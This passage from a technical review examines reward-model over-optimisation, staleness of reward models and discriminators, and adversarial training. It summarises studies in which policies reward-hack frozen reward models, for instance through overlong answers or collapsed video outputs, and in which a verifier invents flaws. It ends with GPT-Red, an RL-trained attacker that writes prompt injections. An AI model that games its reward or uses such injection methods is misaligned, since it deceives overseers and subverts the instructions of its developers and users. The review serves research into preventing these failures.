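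A KL penalty did not raise the peak gold reward either. At a given KL, the gold reward was the same with and without the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

How much further a policy can safely go with more labels is the subject of a more recent paper. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. At best, comparisons can pick out the best answer among those they cover, and the best of m draws is only about σ√(2 log m) above average. For M comparisons and a KL budget K, they prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

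σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), moving the policy further brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation.

Because the useful KL budget grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, further gains require many more labels. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this budget from 7.6 to 14.5 and the maximum gain by 38%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, formulas of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold reward.

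But the proof assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose which answers to compare, and in the experiments all the compared answers came from the starting policy. A policy that has learned from earlier labels produces better answers, so the bound doesn't cover labels on them. The slow logarithmic return therefore applies to buying more labels on the starting policy's answers, and labeling the updated policy's answers may be a better use of the same money.

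### Retraining between rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested fresh answers in the four-round loop described at the start. Their policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. They trained the policy with PPO and ran each set-up with eight random seeds, except for one set-up with four.

In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 and became negative. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL with every method of combining the rounds' preference data, as long as the policy restarted from its original weights. Pooling all the comparisons collected so far gave the highest gold reward, especially at KL values between 50 and 200.

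Pooling combines two advantages. By the fourth round, the reward model trains on four times as much data as in the first, and some of that data is fresh. Another variant, run with four seeds, isolated the effect of freshness by using only the newest comparisons, the same number as in the first round. It also avoided the collapse, so freshness helps by itself, and the extra data adds to the benefit.

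Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores during training. The mismatch shrank until the policy's answers resembled those in the reward model's training data, then grew again as the policy moved past them, with the fastest growth in the first round. This is the pattern one would expect if over-optimisation comes from the policy producing answers unlike those in the training data.

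Combining old reward models was less effective than pooling old data. Averaging the scores or the weights of the reward models from all rounds did not clearly beat using only the newest model. With the larger reward models, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. The worst failures came when each round continued from the previous round's policy. These policies over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, despite newer reward models. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which left the policy's answers too uniform for further training to find better ones. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial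 and final weights helped on average, but did not rescue the runs that had over-optimised badly. A better reward model can therefore prevent further over-optimisation but may be unable to repair a policy that has already over-optimised.

Repeated retraining is also not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model performatively stable if optimising a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's answers produces the same reward model. An existing theorem guarantees convergence to such a point if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO generally breaks the last condition, because a small change in rewards can change the best policy a lot. The two-timescale theorem similarly requires the frozen equilibrium to vary smoothly. A performatively stable reward model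 need not be the best one, since in the bilevel formulation the best one also accounts for the policy's response.

### Updating the reward model during training

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison of a frozen and an updated reward model. Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher, in this case GPT-5-Chat, and only the teacher's written answers were available. The paper's method, generative adversarial distillation, trains a discriminator to score the teacher's answer higher than the student's. The discriminator's score is the student's reward, so the discriminator is the reward model and the student is the policy.

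In the frozen version, the student trained on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data, then the discriminator trained on the student's answers for two passes and was frozen. After about 300 further steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. In the other version, the discriminator kept training alongside the student, and there was no sign of reward hacking.

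The frozen discriminator had been trained for two full passes, so too little training alone does not explain the failure. The paper describes the updated version as stable for thousands of steps, but the whole run had about 2,400. The student and discriminator trained against each other for roughly 1,600 of those, after the warm-up.

The stable version still drifted a little toward longer answers. The 14-billion-parameter student's average answer grew from 322 tokens before distillation to 439 after, well above the teacher's 329. Chi and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length, so the reported results exclude any checkpoints with excessively long answers.

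Replacing a 3-billion-parameter student's equally large discriminator with a stronger 7-billion-parameter one lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.0, below the 49.2 achieved by plain imitation. Chi and colleagues conclude that the student and discriminator must be well matched.

*Cooper* made a similar comparison on mathematics problems. With a fixed reward model, the training reward climbed to nearly 1.0 around step 120, and accuracy on the MATH500 test set fell from 58% to below 52%. When the reward model was continually updated, the training reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters started with an average accuracy of 38.5% on five test sets. Its accuracy fell to 24.8% with the fixed reward model and rose to 42.7% with the updated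 one.

Before training, the fixed reward model judged 89.4% of answers correctly on a standard test, more than other verifiers up to six times its size. The updated version stayed at about 89.7% on the same test throughout training. The policy exploited only the fixed version, even though the two scored almost the same. The test's answers came from other models, and the policy could search for answers unlike any of them.

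Labels are easy to obtain in both of these methods. In distillation, the teacher's answer is always the preferred one, which is correct by definition if the goal is imitation. In *Cooper*, a program compares the policy's final answer with a known solution. When the program accepts an answer, it is right 96% of the time, but it accepts only 63% of correct answers because many are in a format it can't read. The answers it accepts are therefore good positive examples. *Cooper* also uses the program's rejections to check the negative examples, but rejections are weaker evidence, since 28% of the answers it rejected in a separate test were correct.

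Where a program can check the answers, a policy can also train directly on the program's results. The Llama model averaged 42.2% this way, only half a point less than with the updated reward model. Updating the reward model is most needed where no program can check the answers, which is also where labels are hardest to get.

### A current reward model that still failed

Lag is only part of the problem, so updating the reward model often is not always enough, as an example from video generation shows. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator with a reward model that scores the generator's compressed internal representation of a video rather than its frames. Gradients pass straight from the reward model into the generator, which makes exploitation very fast. With a fixed reward model and no other constraint, the videos blurred by step 15 and collapsed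 by step 100.

Su and colleagues then added a loss that kept the generator close to real videos, but this only slowed the decline. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while the share of videos with clear motion fell from 68% to 28%.

Their remedy updates the reward model 5 to 10 times on new samples for every generator update, but this was not enough by itself. In one run, the share of moving videos rose to 90% by step 300 and then fell to 19% by step 750. At a higher generator learning rate, it fell from 84% at step 350 to 17% at step 450. The generator had learned to make nearly static videos, which score very well on measures of frame-to-frame consistency.

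The cause seems to have been the generator's objective, which pushed the generator to reach a score of 0.9. But the reward model barely distinguished generated videos from real ones and gave both about 0.55. Because the target was out of reach, the objective kept pushing the generator to raise a score that carried little information about quality.

The full method, called CoRe, compares each generated video with a real one for the same prompt and stops trying to raise the generated video's score once it matches or exceeds the real one's. This happened on 44% of the generator's steps. CoRe also pulls the features of generated videos towards those of good real videos. Its reward model learns to rank real videos by quality, so that looking real is not enough for a high score.

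Starting from the same checkpoint, 100 steps with the fixed target reduced the share of moving videos to 57%, while the comparison with real videos kept it at 69%. Adding the pull on the features raised it to between 82% and 87%, depending on the table in the paper. Image quality fell somewhat. These figures come from step 600 or earlier, and one of the failed runs was measured at step 750, so they don't show that CoRe would remain stable in a longer run.

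### Labels that the loop makes for itself

Some methods avoid the cost of human labels by having the models produce their own. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a policy against the current reward model. They then pair the new policy's answers with the old policy's, assume the new ones are better, and train the next reward model on these pairs.

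An 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 54.1% over two policy updates, with one reward-model update in between. Three rounds of training against a fixed reward model reached 47.2%. The reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark had risen from 84.7% to 87.0% after a second update.

Labelling newer answers as better fails when the policy over-optimises, because the newer answers are then worse. The next reward model learns from these wrong labels to reward the exploit. In the model with w and u, this is like labels that indicate a positive slope everywhere. The policy then moves past w = 1 and does not return, however fast the reward model learns.

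The method has two safeguards, and both depend on the old reward model. It drops a pair if that model scores the older answer much higher than the newer one, and it keeps the checkpoint that wins most often according to that model. An exploit passes both checks because the old reward model scores it highly. Shi and colleagues warn that the method may over-optimise if it runs for too many iterations. When they ran a second full round, they restarted both models from their original weights.

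In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) use extra computation to make their labels more reliable. They train a generator that writes mathematical proofs and a verifier that looks for flaws and scores each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Each iteration trains the verifier first, and the generator then starts from the verifier's weights. As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the verifier may miss them in a single reading.

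To label a new proof, the system therefore runs the verifier many times. When a run flags a possible flaw, further runs check whether the flaw is real, which is easier than finding it. If these checks confirm enough of the runs that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no run finds a real flaw, the system labels the proof correct. It discards the remaining proofs or sends them to human experts. In the last two iterations, this procedure completely replaced human labelling, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

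Repeated readings work well for flaws that the verifier sometimes catches. If one reading has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, 16 independent readings miss it only 2.8% of the time. The resulting labels are more accurate than those from a single reading, so training on them can improve the verifier. But if a systematic error makes the verifier miss a flaw every time, more readings won't help. The generator starts from the same weights, so it may well have the same error.

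Human experts checked the final model's proofs for the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and judged five of them to be complete solutions. This shows that the whole system learned to write valid proofs, but not how much retraining the verifier contributed.

The project's first training objective for the verifier was also flawed. It rewarded the verifier for predicting the score that experts had given a proof, so the verifier could get the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. More training on this objective would not have discouraged the invention. Shao and colleagues added a reward for reporting real flaws, judged by another model trained on experts' ratings. That model's ratings of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores.

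### Lag or wrong target?

For any answer, the gap between the gold reward and the reward model's score has three parts:

gold − current score = (gold − judge) + (judge − retrained score) + (retrained score − current score).

Here "judge" is the reward that the labels imply, and "retrained score" is the score the reward model would give after full training on plenty of fresh labels for the current policy's answers. In two-timescale theory, the retrained model is the frozen equilibrium.

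The difference between the retrained and current scores is the lag, the only part of the total error that faster updates reduce. The difference between the judge's score and the retrained score is a fitting error, which has to be reduced with a larger or better-designed reward model. The difference between the gold reward and the judge's score is an error in the labels.

A label error moves the point where the policy and reward model settle. In the small model, suppose the judge overvalues detail, so that the learned slope is 1 + b − u instead of 1 − u. The policy then settles at w = 1 + b, where the gold reward is (1 − b²)/2. With b = 0.5 the gold reward is 0.375 instead of 0.5, and with b = 1 the whole gain is lost. None of these values depends on τ, so a faster reward model reduces the overshoot but does not change where the policy settles.

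In the experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Wolf and colleagues, the gold model that judged the policy also supplied the labels, so the labels were correct by definition. The over-optimisation that remained after four rounds in Wolf and colleagues' experiment must therefore have come from the reward model's lag or poor fit. People make systematic mistakes, so training with human labels can also fail in a way that these experiments did not test.

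Frequent retraining may even concentrate the policy on the judge's mistakes. When the reward model is frozen, a policy can exploit quirks that any judge would notice, and fresh labels remove these. The high-scoring bad answers that remain are the ones that also mislead the judge, so each new round of labels confirms their scores. In their survey, Wang and colleagues hypothesise that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often stabilise shared blind spots instead of removing them, though how often this happens is an open question. A performatively stable reward model could keep such blind spots, since retraining would leave it unchanged.

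A developer can tell which error is at work by applying the freezing test for critics to the reward model, retraining a copy on new labels for the current policy's answers. If suspicious answers score highly under the current reward model but poorly under the retrained copy, the cause is lag, and more frequent updates should help. If these answers get poor labels but the copy still scores them highly, the reward model can't represent the difference. If they get good labels and the copy also scores them highly, the developer needs a more reliable judge, such as an expert with more time or a program that checks the facts, to determine whether the answers are good. If that judge rejects them, the labels have to change before retraining can help.

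## What happens when the reward changes faster than the policy can learn?

Updating a reward model more often reduces its lag, but it also changes the policy's objective more often. In two-timescale theory, this is harmless as long as the reward model settles quickly, as a fast critic does. Problems arise if the reward model never settles, if it settles on scores the policy can't use to improve, or if training reuses rewards from an earlier version of the reward model.

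### A reward that never settles

Suppose the policy has one parameter w, the reward is highest at w = c, and each update closes 1% of the distance to c. If c switches between 1 and −1 every m updates, w ends up swinging between −A and A, where

A = (1 − 0.99^m) / (1 + 0.99^m).

For m = 500, A is 0.99, so the policy nearly reaches each target before the target moves. For m = 100, A is 0.46. For m = 1, A is 0.005, and the policy stays near zero, far from both targets. A policy that learns slowly enough follows the average reward, which is useful only if that average is what the developer wants.

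Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a rapidly changing reward on teams of three agents. A language model turned an operator's instruction, for example to avoid collisions, into five weights w₁, …, w₅. These weights defined a potential Φ(s) = Σ wⱼφⱼ(s), where the features φⱼ measured things like closeness to a landmark. Each step from situation s to s′ then earned an extra reward

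F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With fixed weights, this kind of extra reward makes a good policy easier to find without changing which policy is best. In the sum of an episode's discounted rewards, every potential except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out.

In the most extreme condition, the language model issued new weights before every episode. The weights varied partly because the instruction changed on a schedule and partly because the model answered the same instruction differently each time. A freeze schedule kept the weights fixed within each of several phases. A third condition smoothed the weights by mixing 20% of the new weights with 80% of the previous ones before each episode. All teams trained for 100,000 episodes with QMIX, a method that learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team. The table gives mean success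 rates over five random seeds.

| Extra reward | Simple Spread | Level-Based Foraging | SMAC 3m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| New weights every episode | 15.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Weights frozen within phases | 84.1% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Smoothed weights | 86.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

In Simple Spread, where each agent has to cover a different landmark, constantly changing weights ruined performance in all five runs, while the two steadier versions beat training without the extra reward.

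The other two environments did not show this collapse. In Level-Based Foraging, agents must load food together to collect it, and they almost never discovered this without help, so even an erratic extra reward was much better than none. In SMAC 3m, a small StarCraft battle, the agents already won nearly every time, and changing weights mainly made the results less consistent. Keddouri and colleagues suggest that unstable rewards do the most harm where agents can already learn a task moderately well. They present this as a hypothesis because they had only one environment of each kind.

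### Rewards stored under an old objective

The experiment mixes the effect of speed with the effect of outdated rewards, because QMIX learns from a replay buffer, which here held the last 5,000 episodes. Each stored step keeps its original reward, so when the weights changed every episode, nearly all the stored rewards came from old weights. Changing the buffer size and issuing new weights at intermediate intervals could separate the two effects, but Keddouri and colleagues leave both tests to future work.

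Stale rewards alone don't easily explain such a large collapse, because the extra reward was only about 5% of the size of the ordinary one. And if the weights only jittered around a fixed average, replay would average out the jitter, leaving an extra reward with average weights, which is harmless. Smoothing reduces the variance of the jitter to about a ninth if the language model's errors are independent, but it doesn't keep the buffer up to date. A new instruction takes almost full effect within about 20 episodes, when most of the rewards in the buffer still come from the old one.

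The learning algorithm also matters. With VDN, which adds up the agents' values but uses the same kind of replay, success in Simple Spread was 75.2% with constantly changing weights and 80.0% without the extra reward, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds. The right amount of smoothing is also uncertain. In single runs, final success was 85% when new weights counted for half, 86% when they counted for a fifth, and 42% when they counted for a tenth.

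A direct remedy for stale rewards is to recalculate them. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained simulated robots from comparisons of short video clips and rescored the whole replay buffer whenever the reward model changed. On a four-legged walking task, rescoring improved performance substantially over leaving the old rewards in place. Keddouri and colleagues did not try this, although they could have recalculated their extra reward if they had stored the five features with each step.

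On-policy methods avoid the problem by discarding old experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives this as a reason to use policy-gradient methods when the reward model keeps changing. Rescoring old experience with the current reward lets a developer reuse it, but the critic still has to unlearn values it learned from the old rewards.

One abrupt reward change late in training may be enough to damage performance. Keddouri and colleagues took a Simple Spread team with 80% success, fixed the reward weights to match a new instruction, and trained for 5,000 more episodes. Success fell to 0.5% or less for all three instructions they tried. They did not report a control run that resumed training with the old weights, so restarting training may have caused part of the fall.

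### A discriminator that is too accurate

A reward can also be useless after it stops changing. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) froze a GAN's generator at several stages of training and trained a new discriminator against it each time. The discriminator became almost perfect, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even when the generated images were already good.

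They proved that this can happen whenever real and generated images occupy thin sets that barely overlap. A perfect discriminator then exists that outputs 1 around almost every real image and 0 around almost every generated one. It is flat in both places, so a small change to a generated image doesn't change its score. If the actual discriminator is within ε of this one in both value and slope, the gradient of the original generator loss is smaller than

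Mε / (1 − ε),

where M bounds how strongly the generator's output depends on its parameters. With M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the gradient is at most about 0.01. Training the discriminator faster brings it closer to this flat solution.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning gets no gradient through the discriminator, so it has to learn from differences between the scores of its own attempts. A common reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that an attempt is real. Two attempts with D = 0.001 and D = 0.002 then earn about 0.001 and 0.002, and *PDM* (2026) warns in its work on legged robots that noise can easily hide such a small difference. The reward log[D/(1 − D)] gives about −6.9 and −6.2, a much larger difference. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which keeps small differences from disappearing but also amplifies meaningless ones.

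Weakening the discriminator does not always help. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to control a simulated robot arm, using a discriminator that compared its movements with a teacher's. With 100 discriminator updates per training step, the discriminator reached 99.8% accuracy, but the robot's success rate stayed at about 25%. The success rate was still about 26% with a weaker discriminator, which had eight updates per step and 70% to 80% accuracy.

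The large improvement came in a run with a higher policy learning rate. With a similar discriminator, success was 26.2% at a policy learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 68.8% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The runs also differed in length, so this is not a controlled comparison. But a method that used a fixed teacher's scores also reached only 28.1% at the lower rate, so the policy was probably learning too slowly there for any reward, fixed or changing.

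*KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a robot table-game benchmark, shows that balanced training does not guarantee a good policy. A rule froze the discriminator depending on its accuracy. Training was stable and the discriminator's accuracy stayed between 55% and 60%, but the policy played badly. The discriminator's loss was about 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 of random guessing, so its scores carried little information.

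### Waiting for the policy to catch up

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) made the discriminator's schedule depend on the policy's progress. Their policy plays chords to a live melody without knowing what comes next. When they trained it only to fit the melody and follow some musical rules, it over-optimised by repeating a few safe chords. So they added a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with real ones, and gave the policy an extra reward of −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output.

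For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator updated once every five policy updates. After that, it updated only if the reward it gave the policy, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeded 1.0. A sequence earns a reward of 1.0 when the discriminator gives it a 0.63 probability of being real, so the discriminator updated only when it rated the policy's chords as more likely real than not. It made 40 updates in the first phase and 27 during the remaining 800 policy updates. The policy's reward function stayed fixed between these updates, and the discriminator could learn quickly when it did update because its peak learning rate was 180 times the policy's.

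The models compared below differ only in whether training included the discriminator. Harmony is the share of the melody whose notes belong to the current chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns.

| Test | Harmony without | Harmony with | Diversity without | Diversity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test melodies | 0.476 | 0.497 | 20.8 | 26.6 |
| Melodies from an unseen collection | 0.447 | 0.470 | 8.0 | 11.3 |
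| A second model playing the melody | 0.540 | 0.648 | 5.7 | 12.9 |
| Test melodies, GRPO instead of PPO | 0.459 | 0.478 | 16.9 | 26.6 |

Real songs score 27.9 for diversity on the test melodies, so the discriminator restored most of the lost variety without reducing harmony. Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system and rated it higher than an earlier reinforcement-learning system for how fast it adapted and how much control they felt, though the two systems differed in more than the discriminator.

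These results support using a discriminator, but the experiments didn't test its update schedule. Wu and colleagues varied the reward weights, the training algorithm and the discriminator's input, but reported no run in which the discriminator updated at every step or stayed frozen after the first phase. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered harmony to 0.456, so too strong a signal can pull the policy away from the melody.

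### Discriminators that forget

A discriminator that trains only on the policy's newest answers can forget older mistakes. If the policy stops making a mistake for a while, the discriminator gets no new examples of it and may later give it a high score. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in generative adversarial distillation by drawing half of each discriminator batch from a pool of earlier comparisons between the teacher's and the student's answers. The student still trains only on fresh answers, scored by the current discriminator.

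The best possible discriminator gives an answer y the score

log[teacher's probability of y / probability of y among the student answers it trains on] + constant.

Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. If the student moves from 20% A to 80% A, A's reward advantage over B falls from 2.77 to 0 when the discriminator trains only on fresh data. If half the data instead comes from a pool with equal numbers of A and B, the advantage falls from 2.01 to 0.77, less than half as much.

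But the old answers also introduce a bias. Once the student matches the teacher, A should have no advantage, so the remaining 0.77 pushes the student to overuse it. This bias fades as newer answers replace the old ones. The pool held 4,096 comparisons, about 16 updates' worth in a run of 748, so it damped short-term swings but could not keep examples of a mistake that had been absent for more than about 16 updates.

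Ma and colleagues tested two student models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using three judge models and four sets of prompts. Averaged over the prompt sets, scores were 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher with the pool than without it. The amount of discriminator training was the same, because old comparisons from the pool replaced fresh ones. In one pair of runs, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers fell below chance six times without the pool and once with it.

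Unlike stored rewards, these old comparisons stay correct because the teacher's answer is always the preferred one. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a similar store of old examples with several discriminator updates per policy update. It also caps the reward for each token to limit the effect of extreme scores on the policy.

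### One model as solver and verifier

If a single network both solves problems and checks solutions, the two roles can't have separate learning rates for the shared parameters. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on programming problems. The model wrote solutions and scored them in pairs, while real test cases determined which were correct. They describe two ways this training can collapse.

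In the first case, the verifier gives every solution a middling score. Let v be its score for a solution, from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not. If the reward is 1 − |v − y|, a verifier that is right 60% of the time averages 0.6 by answering 0 or 1, and always gets 0.5 by answering 0.5. Hedging therefore lowers the average reward only slightly while the verifier is still weak. Singh and colleagues gave no reward unless v was within 0.2 of y, so a score of 0.5 earned nothing.

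In the second problem, the model writes empty solutions because they are easy to recognise as wrong. To prevent this, the verifier was trained only on pairs with at least one correct solution. Both problems result from what is rewarded, so slower learning would probably only have delayed them.

The solver's reward came from the test cases and never changed, while the verifier trained on the solver's latest solutions. This worked better on all three programming benchmarks than training the verifier on solutions the original model had written in advance. Joint training also solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems at the first attempt than training the solver alone, with the same total number of generated outputs per problem.

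### Fast correction, smooth reward

These methods suggest separating two speeds that a single learning rate ties together. The reward learner should correct its errors quickly, while the reward the policy receives should change smoothly. One way to do this is to change the reward in stages. *FinPercep-RM* (2025), a method for sharpening low-resolution images, starts the generator on a simple, stable reward and moves it to more demanding reward models as training advances.

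Smoothing adds its own lag, however. In the earlier model of over-optimisation, the policy chose a level of detail w, the best level was 1, and the reward model had learned the slope of the gold reward at level u. Now let the policy receive a smoothed version v of what the reward model has learned:

dw/dt = 1 − v, du/dt = τ(w − u), dv/dt = ρ(u − v).

Here τ is the speed of the reward model and ρ the speed of the smoothing, both relative to the policy. The policy settles at every positive τ without smoothing, but with smoothing it settles only if τ + ρ is greater than 1. If both speeds are 0.4, the policy spirals outwards, although it would settle if only the reward model or only the smoothing caused a delay.

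Very slow smoothing can make the policy overshoot even when the reward model is fast. With all three variables starting at zero, τ = 10 and ρ = 0.1, detail rises to 3.47 before falling. That is slightly worse than the peak of 3.40 for an unsmoothed reward model a hundred times slower. With τ = ρ = 10, the policy reaches the best level without overshooting. The smoothing should therefore be slow enough to average out the reward model's jitter but faster than the policy.

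Stopping the updates altogether brings back stale feedback. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), a critic model writes comments on an agent's attempts, and the agent uses them to improve. Freezing the critic lowered the agent's final performance, and in two of the four environments the agent did worse than with standard GRPO.

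## How much must the attacker learn between updates in adversarial training?

Adversarial training puts an inner search for damaging inputs inside each outer update of the model. For an image classifier with parameters θ, the problem is

minimise over θ: Σ max ℓ(θ, x + δ, y), with every pixel's change δ between −ε and ε.

The sum runs over images x with correct labels y, ℓ is the classifier's loss, and the maximum is over δ. The limit ε is often 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps. Danskin's theorem applies to the model's update only if the search gets close to this maximum. How much searching that takes has been hard to determine, first for image classifiers and now for language models, where the attacker is itself a trained network.

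### The inner search in image classifiers

Madry and colleagues set the standard in 2017 with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ℓ), with any pixel beyond ±ε moved back to the limit,

The attacker takes K gradient steps on the perturbation δ before each model update. This is a truncated double loop, but the attacker starts its search afresh for each batch. Each step requires another gradient computation, so training typically takes about K times as long.

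"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, computes the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation δ in one backward pass, so a single loop can update both at once. The method repeats this update m times on each batch and makes fewer passes over the data to compensate. It then carries δ over to the next batch, although δ was built for different images.

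The search that takes the least compute is a single step, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) compared all three on CIFAR-10, speeding up each with the same techniques. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts.

| Attack during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
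|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |
| "Free", 8 repeats per batch | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| One step of 8/255 from zero | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |

A single attack step can therefore give most of the robustness of seven steps, or none. In the second outcome, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, robustness to PGD suddenly drops to zero during training, even on the training images. Stopping the two failed runs before the collapse kept their robust accuracy at about 40%.

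### Why a single step can fail

A single-step attack measures the slope of the loss only where it starts. Suppose the perturbation δ is a single number between 0 and 1 and the loss is 4δ(1 − δ). The slope at zero is positive, so a full step goes to δ = 1, where the loss is zero. Steps of 0.25 stop at δ = 0.5, where the slope is zero and the loss is 1. A model can therefore lower its training loss by curving the loss surface so that the single step skips over the damaging inputs.

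Where each pixel ends up after the attack's step seems to matter. From a zero start, almost every pixel ends at the limit, so the model never trains on smaller changes. From a uniformly random start, a step of size α leaves a pixel short of the limit with probability of about 1 − α/(2ε), which is 50% for a step of 8/255, 37.5% for 10/255 and zero for 16/255. The two settings that collapsed, the zero start and the random start with a 16/255 step, leave almost no pixels short of the limit. This fits Wong and colleagues' view that the training attacks have to span the whole permitted range.

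Some single-step runs collapse only late in training. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), plain single-step training collapsed around epoch 30 and a variant called FAST-FGSM around epoch 180, while training with 7-step PGD did not collapse. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same problem with another one-step attack, so it is not specific to FGSM. It also points out that the model overfits to the attack rather than to the training images, because accuracy against the training attack jumps on test images too.

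*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracked the collapse almost batch by batch. Over 100 batches, accuracy against a 10-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero. This decline began 200 to 300 batches before the collapse and was the only early warning. Monitoring with a 3-step attack did not help, because accuracy against it rose to 86% while accuracy against the 10-step attack fell.

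Pan also measured training loss and robustness along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness fell by about three quarters. The training loss therefore does little to push the weights back once they drift.

The running average stayed robust throughout the event, but this is weak evidence on its own because 100 new batches make up only about 5% of the average. Pan argues that averaging cancels the drift because the drift is random, but the running average of a random walk also drifts, with about a third of the walk's variance. Averaging is more likely to delay the drift than to remove it. In an earlier benchmark, 11 runs collapsed. The running average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of them and had not collapsed by the end of training in the other seven.

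Pan's method resets the weights to their average whenever robustness on validation images drops. He combined it with a loss that keeps the outputs for clean and attacked images close together. With this loss, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none collapsed with them. The resets failed with plain single-step training because the weights drift in a consistent direction and their average drifts with them.

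Two other recent papers describe what the collapsed model has learned, and both accounts are compatible with Pan's. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare it to a model with a backdoor, in which the attack's pattern acts as a trigger that reveals the class. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the model almost completely loses features shared by several classes.

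The single-step attack fails because it searches too little. It always uses the current model's gradient, so it is never out of date, and training the model more slowly would not make the search deeper.

### Attackers that learn

Attacks on language models are texts, and the attacker is often another language model trained by reinforcement learning. Because such an attacker keeps what it has learned in its weights, it can improve over a whole training run, but it can also lag behind the defender or forget old attacks.

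In July 2026, OpenAI described a very large example in *GPT-Red*. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to write prompt injections, which are texts that try to make a model follow instructions its developer or user did not give. They studied the training dynamics in controlled experiments, separate from the main run. In these experiments, the defender had to follow a high-priority instruction while the attacker wrote a lower-priority message. The attacker started from an internal "helpful-only" model and the defender from a smaller GPT-5-series model.

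In each iteration, the attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits one final attack. An attack that breaks the rules of the exercise earns no reward. Both models then update on the outcome. The attacker therefore adapts at two speeds. It revises its draft within an episode, much as PGD revises δ, and its weights change over many episodes. Even with frozen weights, an attacker that could revise its drafts succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts with the same number of queries.

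During training, the attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist the current strategy and rose again when the attacker found another. Simple strategies appeared early, and some stronger, more complex ones appeared only later. Meanwhile, the defender's robustness on held-out tests rose almost steadily, so a fluctuating success rate doesn't necessarily mean that training is cycling without progress.

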